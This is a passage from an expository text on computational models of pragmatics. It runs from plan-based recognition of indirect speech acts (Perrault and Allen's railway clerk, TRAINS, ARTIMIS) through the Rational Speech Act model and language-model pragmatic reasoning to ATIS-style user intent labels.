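The nested rules assume that people know how others make and infer plans. With this knowledge, a speaker can predict what a hearer will conclude and can intend the hearer to conclude it.

### Two ways to get the salt

Ann asks Sam, "Can you pass the salt?" Taken literally, she has asked him to tell her whether he is able to. Suppose that she is his physiotherapist, that he has recently had an operation on his shoulder, and that he takes her question as part of the assessment. He can still reason about her wishes with the simple rules:

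1. Ann wants me to tell her whether I can pass the salt.
2. So she wants to know whether I can.
3. She may want to know this because she wants me to be able to.
4. If she wants me to be able to, she may want me to do it.
5. If I do it she will have the salt, so perhaps she wants some.

Sam answers "Yes" and passes it. He has been helpful, but he doesn't believe that Ann meant him to get beyond the first step or two, so he thinks she only asked a question.

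Now suppose that they are friends having dinner, and the salt is beside Sam's plate. He uses the nested rules:

1. Ann wants me to recognize that she wants me to tell her whether I can pass the salt.
2. So she wants me to recognize that she wants to know whether I can.
3. So she wants me to recognize that she wants me to be able to.
4. So she wants me to recognize that she wants me to pass it.

The last line matches the body of REQUEST, so Sam concludes that Ann has requested the salt. Ann's request is an indirect speech act, which a speaker performs by performing another speech act.

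Ann gets the salt either way, but the difference matters when the hearer can't do what the speaker wants. In Allen and Perrault's example, a passenger asks a clerk, "Do you know when the Windsor train leaves?" Suppose the clerk knows but can't tell him. "Yes" is a complete answer if the passenger asked only whether the clerk knew, but if he was requesting the departure time, the clerk owes him an explanation for not giving it.

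Perrault and Allen used rating heuristics to choose among readings. A reading loses plausibility if the speaker's plan would achieve something that is already true. Ann can see that Sam is able to pass the salt, so literally asking whether he can would be pointless, and the inference has to continue. A reading also loses plausibility if the plan includes an action that the person concerned can't perform, or if the speaker doesn't want its effects. When several conclusions are incompatible, they share the rating.

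Another heuristic favours the nested rules, so the program attributes an intention to communicate wherever it can. It makes an exception when the nested rules lead equally well to incompatible conclusions, because a speaker could not then count on the hearer to draw the right one. This explains why "Do you know that the Rapido is late?" can inform someone that a train is late, whereas "Do you believe that the Rapido is late?" is only a question. If Ann asks Sam whether he *believes* it, she might want him to believe it or want him not to, and he has no reason to favour either, so he takes the question literally. If she asks whether he *knows* it, she might want him to know that the train is late or want him not to know. But she can't keep him ignorant by letting him see that the train is late, so she must be informing him.

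### Searle's account and the conversational postulates

Searle explained in 1975 how a diner recognises "Can you pass the salt?" as a request. The diner assumes that the question has some point. The speaker surely knows that the diner can pass the salt, and is unlikely to be studying his abilities at dinner, so the question probably has a further purpose. The diner also knows that one condition on making a request is that the hearer can do what is asked. The handout *Pragmatics Indirect Speech Acts PHD* (2025) lists this with Searle's other conditions: the speaker wants the hearer to do it, speaks of a future act by the hearer, and is trying to get him to do it. Since people at dinner often want salt, the diner concludes that the speaker is probably asking for it.

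Perrault and Allen called their theory a development of Searle's. The main change is that their hearer needs to know that having the salt within reach is a precondition of passing it, but doesn't need to know the conditions on requests. The same reasoning therefore covers "Is the salt near you?" without new rules. To cover "John asked me to ask you to pass the salt", Perrault and Allen had to add a rule that a speaker who wants a hearer to believe one thing may get him to believe another that he thinks implies it.

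Gordon and Lakoff (1971), in *Conversational postulates*, had proposed a more direct connection. A sincere request requires that the speaker wants the act done, and that the hearer can do it, is willing to, and wouldn't do it unasked. Under their postulates, a speaker can convey a request by asserting the condition about herself ("I want you to pass the salt") or by questioning a condition about the hearer ("Can you pass the salt?", "Will you pass the salt?"). They treated the step from the literal form to the request as a kind of entailment. Morgan (1977), in *Conversational Postulates Revisited*, argued that this was a mistake and that even the word "postulate" was misleading. This seems right, since what a sentence entails doesn't depend on the occasion, and the physiotherapist can ask the same question without requesting anything.

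Perrault and Allen objected that the postulates list which forms work without explaining why. "I want the salt" can be a request, but "Do I want the salt?" can't. On their theory, the question fails because nobody learns her own wishes by asking others, so asking it doesn't belong to any sensible plan. "Does he want to pass the salt?" is a reasonable question, but the answer wouldn't bring the speaker any closer to getting the hearer to pass it.

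Perrault and Allen's own theory has the opposite fault of allowing too much. "Can you reach the salt?" is normally a request, while "Are you able to reach the salt?" normally isn't, although both ask about the same ability and so lead to the same inferences. The linguist Jerrold Sadock suggested that the "can you" form is an idiom that directly makes a request. Gretchen Brown pointed out that this would make it hard to explain why one can answer "Yes" before passing the salt. She proposed "frozen" forms that connect particular wordings to requests while keeping a record of the literal question. Perrault and Allen conceded that they saw no way to handle the contrast between "can you" and "are you able to" unless the heuristics took account of wording. They also couldn't explain why "please" can end "Can you close the window, please?" but not "It's cold in here, please." In 1989 Allen and Elizabeth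 Hinkelman combined the two approaches in a way that is probably closer to what hearers do. They used wording to suggest possible acts and plan reasoning to eliminate the unreasonable ones.

The philosopher Rod Bertolet denies that indirect speech acts exist. In his view, "Can you pass the salt?" is only a question, which functions as a request without being one. But if a passenger asks a clerk whether he knows the departure time, and the clerk is not allowed to reveal it, he owes the passenger a reason for withholding it. It is hard to see why he would if the passenger had only asked about his knowledge and hoped to be told the time.

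### The railway clerk

Allen built these rules into a program that simulated an information clerk at a Toronto railway station. It took simple English sentences and identified the speech acts behind them. Perrault and Allen chose the station because its conversations are short and real, and because passengers want few things. A passenger's expected goal was either to board a departing train or to meet an arriving one. The program worked forwards from the utterance to possible goals and backwards from the two expected goals to possible utterances, until the two chains of inference met.

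After finding a plan, the clerk checked it for obstacles, meaning anything the passenger could not easily achieve without help. This explains why a clerk volunteers information. In an example from Perrault and colleagues, a passenger asks when the next train to Montreal leaves, and the clerk replies, "At 6:15 at Gate 7." The passenger didn't ask about the gate, but he can't board without finding it. In a similar example of theirs, a driver asks where the nearest service station is. If the station is closed, "Two blocks east" alone would mislead him, and "It's closed" makes the directions unnecessary. In the train-station setting, the search for obstacles gives a definite way to decide how much information Grice's maxims of Quantity require.

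The same method handles sentence fragments. A passenger at a Toronto station says only, "The 3:15 train to Windsor?" A train *to* Windsor must be departing, and the passenger evidently wants to board it. He knows the time and the destination but probably not the gate, so the clerk answers, "Gate 8." The program doesn't need to reconstruct the full sentence the passenger might have said.

If a passenger asks "When is the Windsor train?", he could be travelling to Windsor or meeting someone coming from there. The clerk then makes it a goal to find out which, and plans the question "The train to Windsor?" After a "Yes", it continues the original reasoning and answers, "3:15."

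The program could not recognise some other readings. Perrault and Allen noted that "Do you know the secret?" can be an offer to tell it, if both people know that the speaker already knows it. Recognising the offer would have required reasoning about conditional actions, which the program could not do. In another example, an employer asks each job candidate in a room, "Can you write a sort/merge?" Candidates who know that the employer wants to count the people with that skill will take the question literally, not as a request to write one. The program would need the same expectation to interpret the question correctly.

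Israel and Sidner (1981), in *Recognizing Intended Meaning and Speakers' Plans*, modelled speakers who state only a goal and expect a response that meets it. A customer who types "My card was declined again" leaves even more to the hearer, because she reports only an obstacle and the support desk has to infer her goal.

### Mistaken, shared and roundabout plans

The heuristics made the clerk poor at recognising bad plans, because they gave low ratings to any plan that would not work. Martha Pollack took up this problem in the 1980s. In one of her examples, a computer user wants to stop Tom from reading the user's mail file and asks how to make it readable only by the faculty. Tom is the system manager, so permissions don't apply to him. A good adviser gives the command and adds that it won't keep Tom out. To do that, the adviser must attribute to the user a belief that the adviser does not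 share. Pollack therefore distinguished knowing a recipe for doing something from having a plan, which she defined as a set of beliefs and intentions, any of which may be mistaken.

To account for longer conversations, Barbara Grosz and Candace Sidner proposed in 1986 that a conversation divides into segments, each with its own purpose, and that one segment's purpose may contribute to another's. Their theory includes a separate record of what the speakers are attending to. When a digression ends, its contents drop out of that record, so "it" can refer to something the speakers discussed before the digression.

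They later argued that one person's plan is the wrong starting point for explaining cooperation. Two children, one with blue blocks and the other with green, decide to build a tower of both colours. The children have a shared plan, rather than separate plans for a blue tower and a green tower whose gaps happen to match. A shared plan requires mutual beliefs about how to build the tower and who intends to do what. On this view, much of what the children say serves to establish those beliefs. For example, "I'll do the bottom" makes little sense as a step in a plan the child could carry out alone.

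Perrault and Allen had treated "want" and "intend" as the same, but a person who wants both to finish a report tonight and to go to bed early can't sensibly intend both. Cohen and Hector Levesque published a logic of intention in 1990 in which an agent who intends something keeps it as a goal until she believes that she has achieved it, that it is impossible, or that her reason for it no longer applies. They derived requests and other speech acts from this logic instead of defining each one separately. When two people have a joint intention and one of them discovers that the goal is already achieved or out of reach, she must also try to make this mutually believed. This gives partners a reason to say "Done" or "Got it" without being asked.

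Mutual belief also answered an objection that the Toronto group had anticipated. Perrault and Allen conceded that Strawson's and Schiffer's counterexamples applied to their definition of INFORM, because it required only one level of recognition. Cohen had already found a way to store the endless series of beliefs in a computer's finite memory, using a circular data structure in which one entry points back to an earlier one.

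In the 1990s Mark Lee and Yorick Wilks at the University of Sheffield used plans to explain implicature. They considered the cooperative principle too vague for a computer, so they relied on rationality instead, much as Kasher had proposed for people. Their program, ViewGen, first finds a plan that connects an utterance to a likely goal, and then checks whether a shorter plan would have achieved the same goal. If so, it infers that the speaker had a further goal. For example, a novice asks, "Can I switch off the computer now?" and an expert replies, "You will damage the hard drive." A plain "No" would have been quicker, so ViewGen infers that the expert also wants to teach the novice something. A speaker may also choose a longer plan to avoid a subject. Someone who has let the cakes burn may answer "Have you checked the cakes in the oven?" with "I was watching the water boiling in the pan."

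When a speaker asserts something he evidently doesn't believe, ViewGen treats it as irony only after ruling out a lie and a mistake. Suppose Simon hears that the system has deleted David's files and remarks that David will be happy. Simon can't be mistaken, because he knows how David feels about his files. He can't be trying to deceive the system either, because he knows that it has this information too. ViewGen therefore infers an implicature, that Simon means the opposite of what he said.

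Lee and Wilks left open whether their theory covered all of Grice's implicatures. They measured a plan's efficiency by counting its steps, but that number depends on how the programmer divides actions into operators, so the same remark could be roundabout in one program and direct in another. Their method does at least identify a particular extra goal, which Grice's reasoning often fails to do.

### Answering a stranger

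All these theories have trouble explaining why people respond to a stranger in the street who asks, "Do you have the time?" On the plan-based account, the hearer recognizes that the stranger wants to know the time, adopts this as her own goal, and answers to achieve it. In *Discourse Obligations in Dialogue Processing* (1994), Traum and Allen objected that she may not care whether the stranger finds out. The two have no shared plan or joint intention, since they have never met. Yet people normally respond, even if only to say that they don't know. Politicians at press conferences also respond to questions they are determined not to answer.

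Traum and Allen concluded that people often act from obligation. A question obliges the hearer to answer it, and a request obliges her to accept or refuse it and let the speaker know which. If she doesn't understand an utterance, she is obliged to sort out the problem. A promise obliges the speaker to keep it. Obligations differ from goals, because a child may have to apologize for hitting her brother when she would rather not. An obligation is also more than an expectation, because there is often nothing wrong with doing something unexpected.

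A defender of plans could reply that the hearer has a goal of her own, such as not seeming rude. But this goal would have to arise every time somebody asks her something, whatever else she wants, so a theory that includes it has in effect adopted Traum and Allen's rule about questions.

They tested the idea in TRAINS-93, a University of Rochester system that helped a user plan rail freight. In one dialogue the user begins, "We better ship a boxcar of oranges to Bath by 8 AM." The system interprets this as a suggestion for a joint goal and answers, "Okay." When the user says that there are oranges at Corning and adds "Right?", the question obliges the system to answer, so it checks its database and replies, "Right." The system always deals with obligations first. If there are none and it has the turn to speak, it says what it already intends to say, then attends to anything not yet confirmed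 or agreed, and only then pursues its larger goals. If the user falls silent, it pursues those goals by proposing parts of the plan itself.

This order of priorities let the system answer questions without first working out why the user had asked them. Traum and Allen argued that this made the program much simpler than a purely plan-based one. They kept the plans because the system still needed them to decide which engine should fetch the oranges. They described obligations as an addition to the plan-based model, not a replacement, and admitted that choosing actions to satisfy both goals and obligations raises new problems. TRAINS was not a hard test of the theory, since the system and its user both wanted the oranges to arrive, and the cases of the stranger and the politician remained thought experiments.

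### The cost of working out a plan

In 1996 the Rochester group reported that most native speakers of English could use TRAINS-95, a successor to TRAINS-93, with almost no training, even though its speech recognizer often got their words wrong. The task was narrower than before, mainly finding good routes for trains across a map.

France Télécom went further towards a commercial service with ARTIMIS, which David Sadek and his colleagues developed during the 1990s. Its central component, a theorem prover that worked with a logic of belief and intention, derived each reply from general principles of rational and cooperative behaviour, without a script. A demonstration version took spoken questions from callers looking for the company's telephone information services, such as weather forecasts and job advertisements. The same research supplied the definitions of "inform" and "request" in FIPA-ACL,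 a language for messages between programs. Systems like ARTIMIS and TRAINS showed that a program could converse sensibly by reasoning about goals, in domains where its designers could foresee nearly all of them.

One objection is the amount of computation the search requires. Several rules usually apply at each step and none is certain, so the number of possible plans grows quickly. Tom Bylander showed in the early 1990s that planning can be extremely hard even in a simplified form with no variables and no beliefs about beliefs. In the worst cases, the running time of every known method grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

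Perrault and Allen expected critics to call theirs a complicated solution to an apparently simple problem. They replied that an efficient program would almost certainly take short cuts, going straight from "Can you …?" to a request, and that a colleague's system already did so. They thought unusual forms such as "John asked me to ask you to leave" would still require some searching, and that the full theory would still be needed to check whether the short cuts gave the right results. They defend the theory well, but concede that a program can handle most everyday requests without it.

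The other objection is that somebody has to write down all the knowledge by hand. Describing a new domain is most of the work, even if in principle it is all a designer has to do, since the inference rules are general and don't depend on the language. The railway clerk had two expected goals, whereas a bank's support desk would need operators for blocks, limits, refunds, stolen cards and forgotten passwords, each with its preconditions and effects. To understand "again" in "My card was declined again", it would also need a description of last week's remedy and of what its failure implies. Most companies chose methods that required much less handwritten knowledge.

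Even a complete set of operators would not determine how to weigh one reading against another. The heuristics specify which readings should become more or less plausible, but not by how much, so a designer has to choose the numbers. Later models of the hearer calculate these numbers as probabilities.

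## Recognising intentions by probability: the Rational Speech Act model

The Rational Speech Act (RSA) model is the most widely used model that treats understanding as a calculation of probabilities. In it, a listener considers several possibilities, estimates how likely a sensible speaker would be to choose the words used if each were true, and updates their beliefs to match. Two Stanford psychologists, Michael Frank and Noah Goodman, published the first version in 2012. *The Rational Speech Act Framework* (Degen, 2023) describes a decade of rapid development.

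### Two listeners and a speaker

In the Rational Speech Act model, a pragmatic listener interprets a remark by imagining a speaker choosing her words. The imagined speaker chooses them for a literal listener, who believes what the words mean without considering why she chose them. The formulas below follow *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* (Goodman and Frank, 2016).

Let *w* be a possible state of the world and *u* an utterance. P(*w*) is the prior probability of *w*, meaning how likely it seemed before anyone spoke. The literal listener's belief in *w* after hearing *u* is

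L₀(*w* | *u*) ∝ ⟦*u*⟧(*w*) × P(*w*).

The term ⟦*u*⟧(*w*) is 1 if *u* is literally true in *w* and 0 if it is false. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing the right-hand side for each state by the total over all states gives probabilities that add up to 1. The literal listener therefore rules out the states in which the utterance is false and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged.

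The speaker knows the true state and chooses from a fixed set of utterances:

S₁(*u* | *w*) ∝ exp(α × U(*u*, *w*)), where U(*u*, *w*) = ln L₀(*w* | *u*) − C(*u*).

U is the utility of the utterance to the speaker. Its first part, ln L₀(*w* | *u*), is the natural logarithm of the probability that the literal listener would give to the true state. It is zero if the utterance would make him certain of the truth, and it falls without limit as that probability approaches zero. C(*u*) is the cost of the utterance, such as the effort of saying a long sentence. The function exp turns utilities into positive weights. The number α measures the speaker's rationality. As α approaches 0, she picks at random among the true utterances, and as it grows, she more reliably picks the one with the highest utility. If C(*u*) is zero for every utterance, exp and ln cancel out, and the weight of an utterance is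 L₀(*w* | *u*) raised to the power α.

Finally, the pragmatic listener applies Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

L₁(*w* | *u*) ∝ S₁(*u* | *w*) × P(*w*).

He believes in a state to the extent that it was likely beforehand and would have led the speaker to say what she said.

### "Some" and "all" in numbers

A teacher who has marked an exam says, "Some of the students passed." Suppose that either some but not all of them passed or all of them did, and that these two states are equally likely. Suppose also that she can say only "some" or "all", that neither word has a cost, and that α is 1.

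1. The literal listener gives each state a probability of 1/2 on hearing "some", which is true in both. On hearing "all", he gives the second state a probability of 1.
2. If some but not all passed, "some" has a weight of 1/2 and "all" has a weight of 0, so the speaker says "some" with probability 1. If all passed, the weights are 1/2 and 1, which add up to 3/2. She then says "some" with probability 1/3 and "all" with probability 2/3.
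3. The pragmatic listener hears "some". For "not all" he multiplies 1 by the prior of 1/2 and gets 1/2. For "all" he multiplies 1/3 by 1/2 and gets 1/6. The total is 2/3, so "not all" has a probability of 3/4 and "all" has 1/4.

With α at 4, the speaker more strongly prefers the more informative word. If all the students passed, "some" has a weight of (1/2)⁴, or 1/16, against 1 for "all", so she says "some" with probability 1/17. The listener compares 1 × 1/2 = 17/34 for "not all" with 1/17 × 1/2 = 1/34 for "all". The total is 18/34, so "not all" has a probability of 17/18.

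The result also depends on the priors. If everyone nearly always passes, so that "all" has a prior probability of 0.9, the same calculation with α back at 1 gives "not all" a probability of only 0.19. The remark has almost doubled that probability, from 0.10, but the listener still thinks everybody probably passed.

The model makes precise the change that Patrick Rysiew wanted in Grice's definition, from what the speaker *has to* think to what she *probably* thinks. It doesn't answer Wayne Davis's objection that Grice's reasoning yields too many implicatures, because the result depends on which utterances are in the set. Without "all", the speaker has to say "some" in either state, so the listener learns nothing and the probability of "not all" stays at 1/2. If the set includes "some", "all" and "some but not all", the implicature also disappears. When "some but not all" is true, that phrase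 has a weight of 1 and "some" has 1/2, so the speaker says "some" with probability 1/3, the same as when all the students passed. Linguists call this the symmetry problem. Adding a penalty for the longer phrase brings the implicature back, though if the penalty cuts the phrase's weight to a quarter, the probability of "not all" only reaches 2/3. Davis asked why we compare "some" with "all" and not with "13%", and in RSA the reason is that the modeller chose to include "all" in the set.

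### Where the maxims went

Goodman and Frank say that RSA replaces Grice's maxims with a single, utility-based version of the cooperative principle. The logarithm covers the first maxim of Quantity, since a speaker's utility rises as the listener becomes surer of the true state. It also covers the first maxim of Quality, because a false utterance has a utility of minus infinity. If the speaker isn't sure what the true state is, she averages the utility over every state she thinks possible. A sentence is therefore ruled out if it would be false in even one of those states, which is stricter than Grice's requirement of adequate evidence.

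The cost term produces effects like those of Manner, but mainly brevity, and it does not reward telling a story in order. For Relation, a modeller can add a topic and let the speaker gain only from informing the listener about it. Surplus information then brings her no gain and may take effort, which is roughly the second maxim of Quantity. A modeller can also add a utility for kindness, which covers Grice's suggestion that "Be polite" might be a maxim of another sort. This flexibility is useful, but it makes the framework hard to refute, since a modeller whose predictions fail can usually try another term.

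A listener may have to work out the topic as well. Let *s* stand for whatever he doesn't know about the speaker, such as what she wants to talk about. He then infers both things together:

L₁(*w*, *s* | *u*) ∝ S₁(*u* | *w*, *s*) × P(*s*) × P(*w*).

Suppose a friend says that her electric kettle cost a thousand dollars. Hardly any kettle costs that much, so she is unlikely to be reporting the price. But if she wants to express how she feels about the price, "a thousand dollars" works well, because anybody who had paid that much would be upset. The listener concludes that she paid about fifty dollars and thinks it was too much. A bank's dialogue system could use the same method to weigh whether a customer who writes "My card was declined again" wants help or wants to put a complaint on file, provided somebody could estimate how often customers with each goal write those words.

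### Betting on blue squares

Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, tested the model on sets of three objects that differed in two features, such as colour and shape. They recruited 745 people in the United States online and gave each person a single trial, according to their *Supplementary Materials for Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (2012). Of these, 206 acted as speakers and bet on which word they would use for a particular object, for example "blue" or "circle". Another 263 acted as listeners, who read that someone had used one of these words and bet on which object the person meant. The other 276 did the same task as the listeners, but with a word they didn't know. Their bets measured how much each object stood out, and Frank and Goodman used these measurements as the model's priors.

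Suppose a speaker wants to identify one of three objects: a blue square, a blue circle or a green square. With α at 1 and equal word costs, a word's weight is one divided by the number of objects it fits. A speaker who means the blue circle says "blue" with probability 1/3, because "blue" fits two objects and "circle" fits one. A speaker who means the blue square says "blue" with probability 1/2, because "blue" and "square" each fit two objects. If the objects stand out equally, a listener who hears "blue" should therefore assign a probability of 60% to the blue square and 40% to the blue circle.

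The speakers' average bets had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's predictions, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The correlation was 0.99 for the listeners' bets, or 0.87 excluding cases where the model predicted 0% or 100%.

These figures are weaker evidence for RSA than they appear. In *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021) pointed out that the word fitted only one object in about a third of the original trials, and that in about 40% no reasoning could identify the intended object. Only about 17% resembled the blue square example, where thinking about the speaker should lead a listener to one object. They repeated the experiment with 3,374 people and compared RSA with a simpler model, whose listener considers only which objects the word fits and how much each object stands out. The simpler model matched listeners' responses slightly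 better, with a correlation of 0.89 against 0.87.

The speakers behaved much as RSA predicts. Shown a blue boot, a blue mitt and a green boot, 94% of those describing the mitt chose "mitt" over "blue". But the listeners who saw "blue" divided almost evenly, with 49% choosing the blue boot and 51% the mitt. In a second experiment, 64% of those given a colour word chose the blue boot, which is close to the model's prediction, while those given "boot" showed no such preference. Participants did one trial on a web page, with no partner and nothing at stake, so they had little reason to think hard about why somebody wrote "blue". Still, the experiment that made RSA famous supports its account of speakers much better than its account of listeners.

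### What the speaker has seen

*Knowledge and Implicature* (Goodman and Stuhlmüller, 2013) provides better evidence about listeners. In one story, Laura's company almost always gets letters with cheques inside, and today she has received three. She rings to say that she has opened two of them, and adds, "Some of the letters have checks inside." Participants divided $100 among the possible numbers of letters with cheques, before and after reading her remark. In other versions she had looked at one letter, or at all three. Each of the fifty participants saw all three levels of knowledge, in different stories.

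The model predicts that "some" suggests "not all" only if Laura has looked in all three envelopes. If she has opened two and found two cheques, she can't risk saying "all", because the third envelope might be empty. She has to say "some" whatever is in it, so the listener can't infer anything about its contents from her choice.

The bets followed this pattern. People bet much less on three cheques than on two when Laura had seen every letter, but Goodman and Stuhlmüller found no significant difference when she had seen only one or two. They excluded from this comparison people who didn't accept the premise, such as those who thought Laura probably knew about all three letters although she had opened only one.

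A second experiment tested number words on another fifty people. The model assumed that "one" literally means "at least one" and that we infer "exactly one". If Laura has looked at two letters and says that one has a cheque, the other is empty, so there can't be three cheques, but there may well be two. People bet significantly less on three than on one, but not significantly less on two than on one. Across both experiments, the model's predictions correlated at 0.96 with the average bets when α was 3.4, and at 0.95 in a version of the model that used everyone's answers.

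This partly answers another of Davis's questions, why "some" usually conveys that "all" is false rather than that the speaker doesn't know whether it's true. Listeners draw the stronger conclusion when they think the speaker knows. The result also counts against theories in which grammar inserts "but not all" regardless of what the speaker knows, although Goodman and Stuhlmüller accept that such theories could add a check on her knowledge. An online course chapter, *Modeling pragmatic inference*, extends the model to the more common case where the listener isn't told how much the speaker has seen and has to infer that from her words too.

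### What the listener recognizes

Supporters often present RSA as a mathematical version of Grice's theory. Spinoso-Di Piano, Austin and colleagues (2025), in *(RSA)²*, write that RSA "explicitly models speaker intentions". In one sense it does, since the modelled speaker aims to make the literal listener believe the truth. This corresponds to the first of Grice's three intentions, to produce a response in the hearer.

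The standard model has nothing that corresponds to the other two intentions. The speaker has in mind a literal listener who never reasons about speakers, so she can't intend him to recognize her intention, let alone to believe her because he recognizes it. The pragmatic listener does reason about her, but she doesn't know that he exists. In the exam example, the literal listener gives the two states equal probabilities both before and after he hears "some". If some students failed, the speaker says "some" only because "all" would be false. When the pragmatic listener concludes that not everyone passed, he has therefore learned something she was not trying to tell him. Allen and Perrault had simple rules for inferring anybody's plans, even those of a burglar trying to hide them, and nested rules for inferring what a speaker wants the hearer to recognize. RSA's pragmatic listener makes only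 the simple kind of inference.

A modeller can add a more sophisticated speaker, who chooses her words with the pragmatic listener in mind. She can count on him to infer "not all" from "some", as Grice's definition of implicature requires. But only a still more sophisticated listener would recognize that she was counting on him to do so, and so on. Strawson and Schiffer could not bring this series to an end. People may not reason through many of these levels. Goodman and Frank report that participants mostly guessed when a puzzle required this deeper reasoning, though in one study about 15% showed some sign of it.

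Goodman and Frank describe RSA as an account of what language users can do, not of the mental steps by which they do it. Geurts and Rubio-Fernández defended Grice in much the same way. The defence helps RSA less, because Grice thought that hearers recognize speakers' intentions, and RSA omits this even from its description of the task. For many purposes this won't matter, since a bank's system that correctly infers what a customer wants can help her whether or not it represents her as wanting to be understood. It would matter if the system had to distinguish what she meant to communicate from what she revealed without meaning to.

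The utility function also assumes that the speaker wants to inform the listener. Zheng, Li and Beaver (2026), in *Strategic Dialogue Assessment*, argue that a utility based on Grice's maxims works well when people share a goal but doesn't extend naturally to cross-examination, where following the maxims rarely gets a witness what he wants. In their example, a lawyer accuses a flight attendant of falsifying a report, and she answers that, to her knowledge, a colleague once corrected one. A listener who assumes that she is being informative will conclude that she never falsified a report herself. RSA would have misled Samuel Bronston's questioner in the same way. A modeller can give the speaker selfish goals within the same mathematics, but must first specify what those goals are.

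### Letting a language model fill in the list

Goodman and Stuhlmüller needed only "none", "some", "all" and a few numbers. For "My card was declined again", a designer would have to list the messages the customer could have sent instead and everything she might have meant. Goodman and Frank left open where the alternatives come from, and warned that the calculation becomes impractical when there are very many. Language models can at least generate the alternative messages and possible meanings.

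*On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) applied the RSA model to a party game. One player sees a number on a scale between two opposites and gives a clue, and the other guesses the number. For 70 on a scale from hot (0) to cold (100), a good human clue was "early winter", and people's guesses averaged 76.3. In the RSA version, a language model acts as the literal listener by estimating which numbers a clue suggests. It also writes a clue for each possible number. The speaker chooses among these alternative clues, favouring those from which the literal listener is likely to guess the right number.

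This method produced significantly better clues than asking the language model for one directly, even when the model could reason step by step first. It did not significantly improve the guesses. The largest models already guessed about as accurately as people, and the added calculation sometimes made their guesses worse. For example, when the right answer lay near one end of the scale, the calculation could make the model less confident of it, plausibly because other clues on the list pointed to the same end.

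RSA has a particular difficulty with irony. If someone looks out at a blizzard and says, "The weather is amazing," the literal listener gives a probability of zero to every state except amazing weather. The speaker would then never use the sentence for bad weather, so the pragmatic listener can't arrive at "terrible" however hard it snows. The kettle model escapes by inferring that the speaker wants to express a feeling. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues instead have the listener infer a rhetorical strategy, such as speaking literally, ironically or with exaggeration. Each strategy *r* has its own rule for what an utterance can convey, and the listener combines the results:

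L₁(*m* | *u*) = Σᵣ L₁(*m* | *u*, *r*) × P(*r* | *u*).

Here *m* is the intended meaning, and Σᵣ sums over all the strategies. The full version also makes each term depend on the context, here the blizzard. Suppose the listener thinks the speaker is 80% likely to be ironic and 20% likely to be literal. If an ironic speaker would certainly mean "terrible", that meaning gets a probability of 0.8.

A version of the model that considers rhetorical strategies such as irony predicted people's interpretations of remarks about prices and the weather as well as or better than models that infer the speaker's feelings. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues also combined it with language models, which can interpret figurative remarks too literally. In one story, a teacher says of a pupil who has failed an entrance test, "This one is really sharp." A small model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, assigned a 99% probability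 to the reading that the pupil is clever. Adding the strategies improved the interpretation of ironic remarks. The method is easier to apply because it doesn't need to know why the teacher is being ironic. But a listener may need to know whether the teacher is joking or asking for help with the pupil, and recognising the irony is not enough to determine that.

### Checking the maxims one by one

Other researchers have returned to Grice's maxims. In *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning* (July 2026), Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke described programs that follow a fixed series of steps, some of which use a language model. "Proposers" use it to write possible utterances or interpretations, and "evaluators" use it to judge them.

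One program uses a language model to interpret remarks such as "Black Bart caused the sheriff to die." It considers two possible events, a typical killing and an unusual one, and proposes ordinary ways of describing each. If one of these descriptions is simpler than what the speaker said, the program rules that event out. Since "killed" is simpler than "caused to die", the killing was presumably not typical. The program found the unusual meaning in such remarks about 80% of the time, whereas the same language model nearly always chose the typical event when asked directly.

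The most ambitious program carries out the reasoning Grice described. For example, Betsy has been to a talent show, and when you ask how your friend Alex did, she replies, "Alex sang a song." An evaluator checks whether the reply breaks each maxim on a list. A second evaluator picks the most plausible violation, which in this case is giving too little information. A proposer then writes four interpretations that would explain the violation. The program matches each interpretation to one of four answer choices and chooses the answer with the most matches, which here should be that Alex's performance was dull.

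Tsvilodub and colleagues tested the program on 24 such stories, each with five different replies, and on 20 stories from earlier research. They had also given the 24 stories to 285 people. On average, the program chose the intended meaning more often than a language model that answered in a single step. But it did nearly as well with no maxims, when the proposer simply suggested interpretations. It also beat the single-step model when they replaced the maxims with absurd assumptions, such as that Betsy's reply is relevant to building a house.

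The evaluator, which ran on GPT-3.5, did much worse than the proposer. It flagged almost every maxim as broken, whatever the reply, while people asked the same question were reluctant to say that a speaker had broken any. People rated the proposer's interpretations about as natural as ones the researchers had written. Tsvilodub and colleagues speculate that a hearer may need only a good supply of interpretations that suit the context, without first checking the maxims. This idea fits Allott's complaint about the maxims, but it doesn't refute Grice, who required only that the hearer *could* reach the implicature by reasoning from them.

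The program helped the weaker language models, GPT-3.5 and a small version of Llama 3.1. GPT-4o, an old model by 2026, did little better with the extra steps than when simply asked what Betsy meant.

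## What builders of dialogue systems mean by user intent

Until language models became the standard approach, recognising a user's intent in a commercial dialogue system usually meant choosing a label from a list. Intent in this sense is much simpler than Grice's "intention", despite the similar name. A program can learn to choose the label from examples, and a developer can score its choices.

### How intent became a label

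GUS, a travel program from 1977, only planned return trips to a city in California. Every client wanted such a trip, so the program only had to fill in a form with the details. A system that handles several tasks must first decide which form to use, a step developers came to call intent recognition.

The standard test for recognizing user intent came from ATIS, the Air Travel Information System project. From about 1990, researchers funded by the American government recorded people asking a computer about flights, fares and airport transport. At first they scored a system by whether it retrieved the right answer from an airline database. Later researchers labeled each query with an intent, such as "flight" or "airfare", and tagged each word with the slot it filled, if any.

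Suppose a traveller says, "Get me a morning flight from Denver to Boston tomorrow. My sister's getting married there at two." A system of this kind reduces her request to:

- intent: book flight
- origin: Denver
- destination: Boston
- date: tomorrow
- departure time: morning

It tags "get", "me" and everything about the wedding as filling no slot. A flight that leaves at ten fits the form, but the journey takes about four hours and Boston is two hours ahead of Denver, so she would land at about four and miss the ceremony.

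The system has made no mistake by the standards of ATIS. By the late 2010s, the best programs chose the right label for about 97% of the ATIS test queries, but more than 70% of the queries have the label "flight", which makes a high score easier to reach.

The same design went into telephone services and voice assistants. *An Enactivist account of Mind Reading in Natural Language Understanding* (Wallis, 2022) describes how it works in VoiceXML, a standard for spoken dialogue. A caller who says "I want to fly to London next Tuesday" fills the destination and date slots at once, without waiting for the questions. The form also settles what "London" means. In a newspaper it might mean the British government, but on a flight booking form it means a place with an airport. Once the system has picked a form, however, the caller has to finish it unless the designer provided a way out. People who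 change their minds often have to start over.

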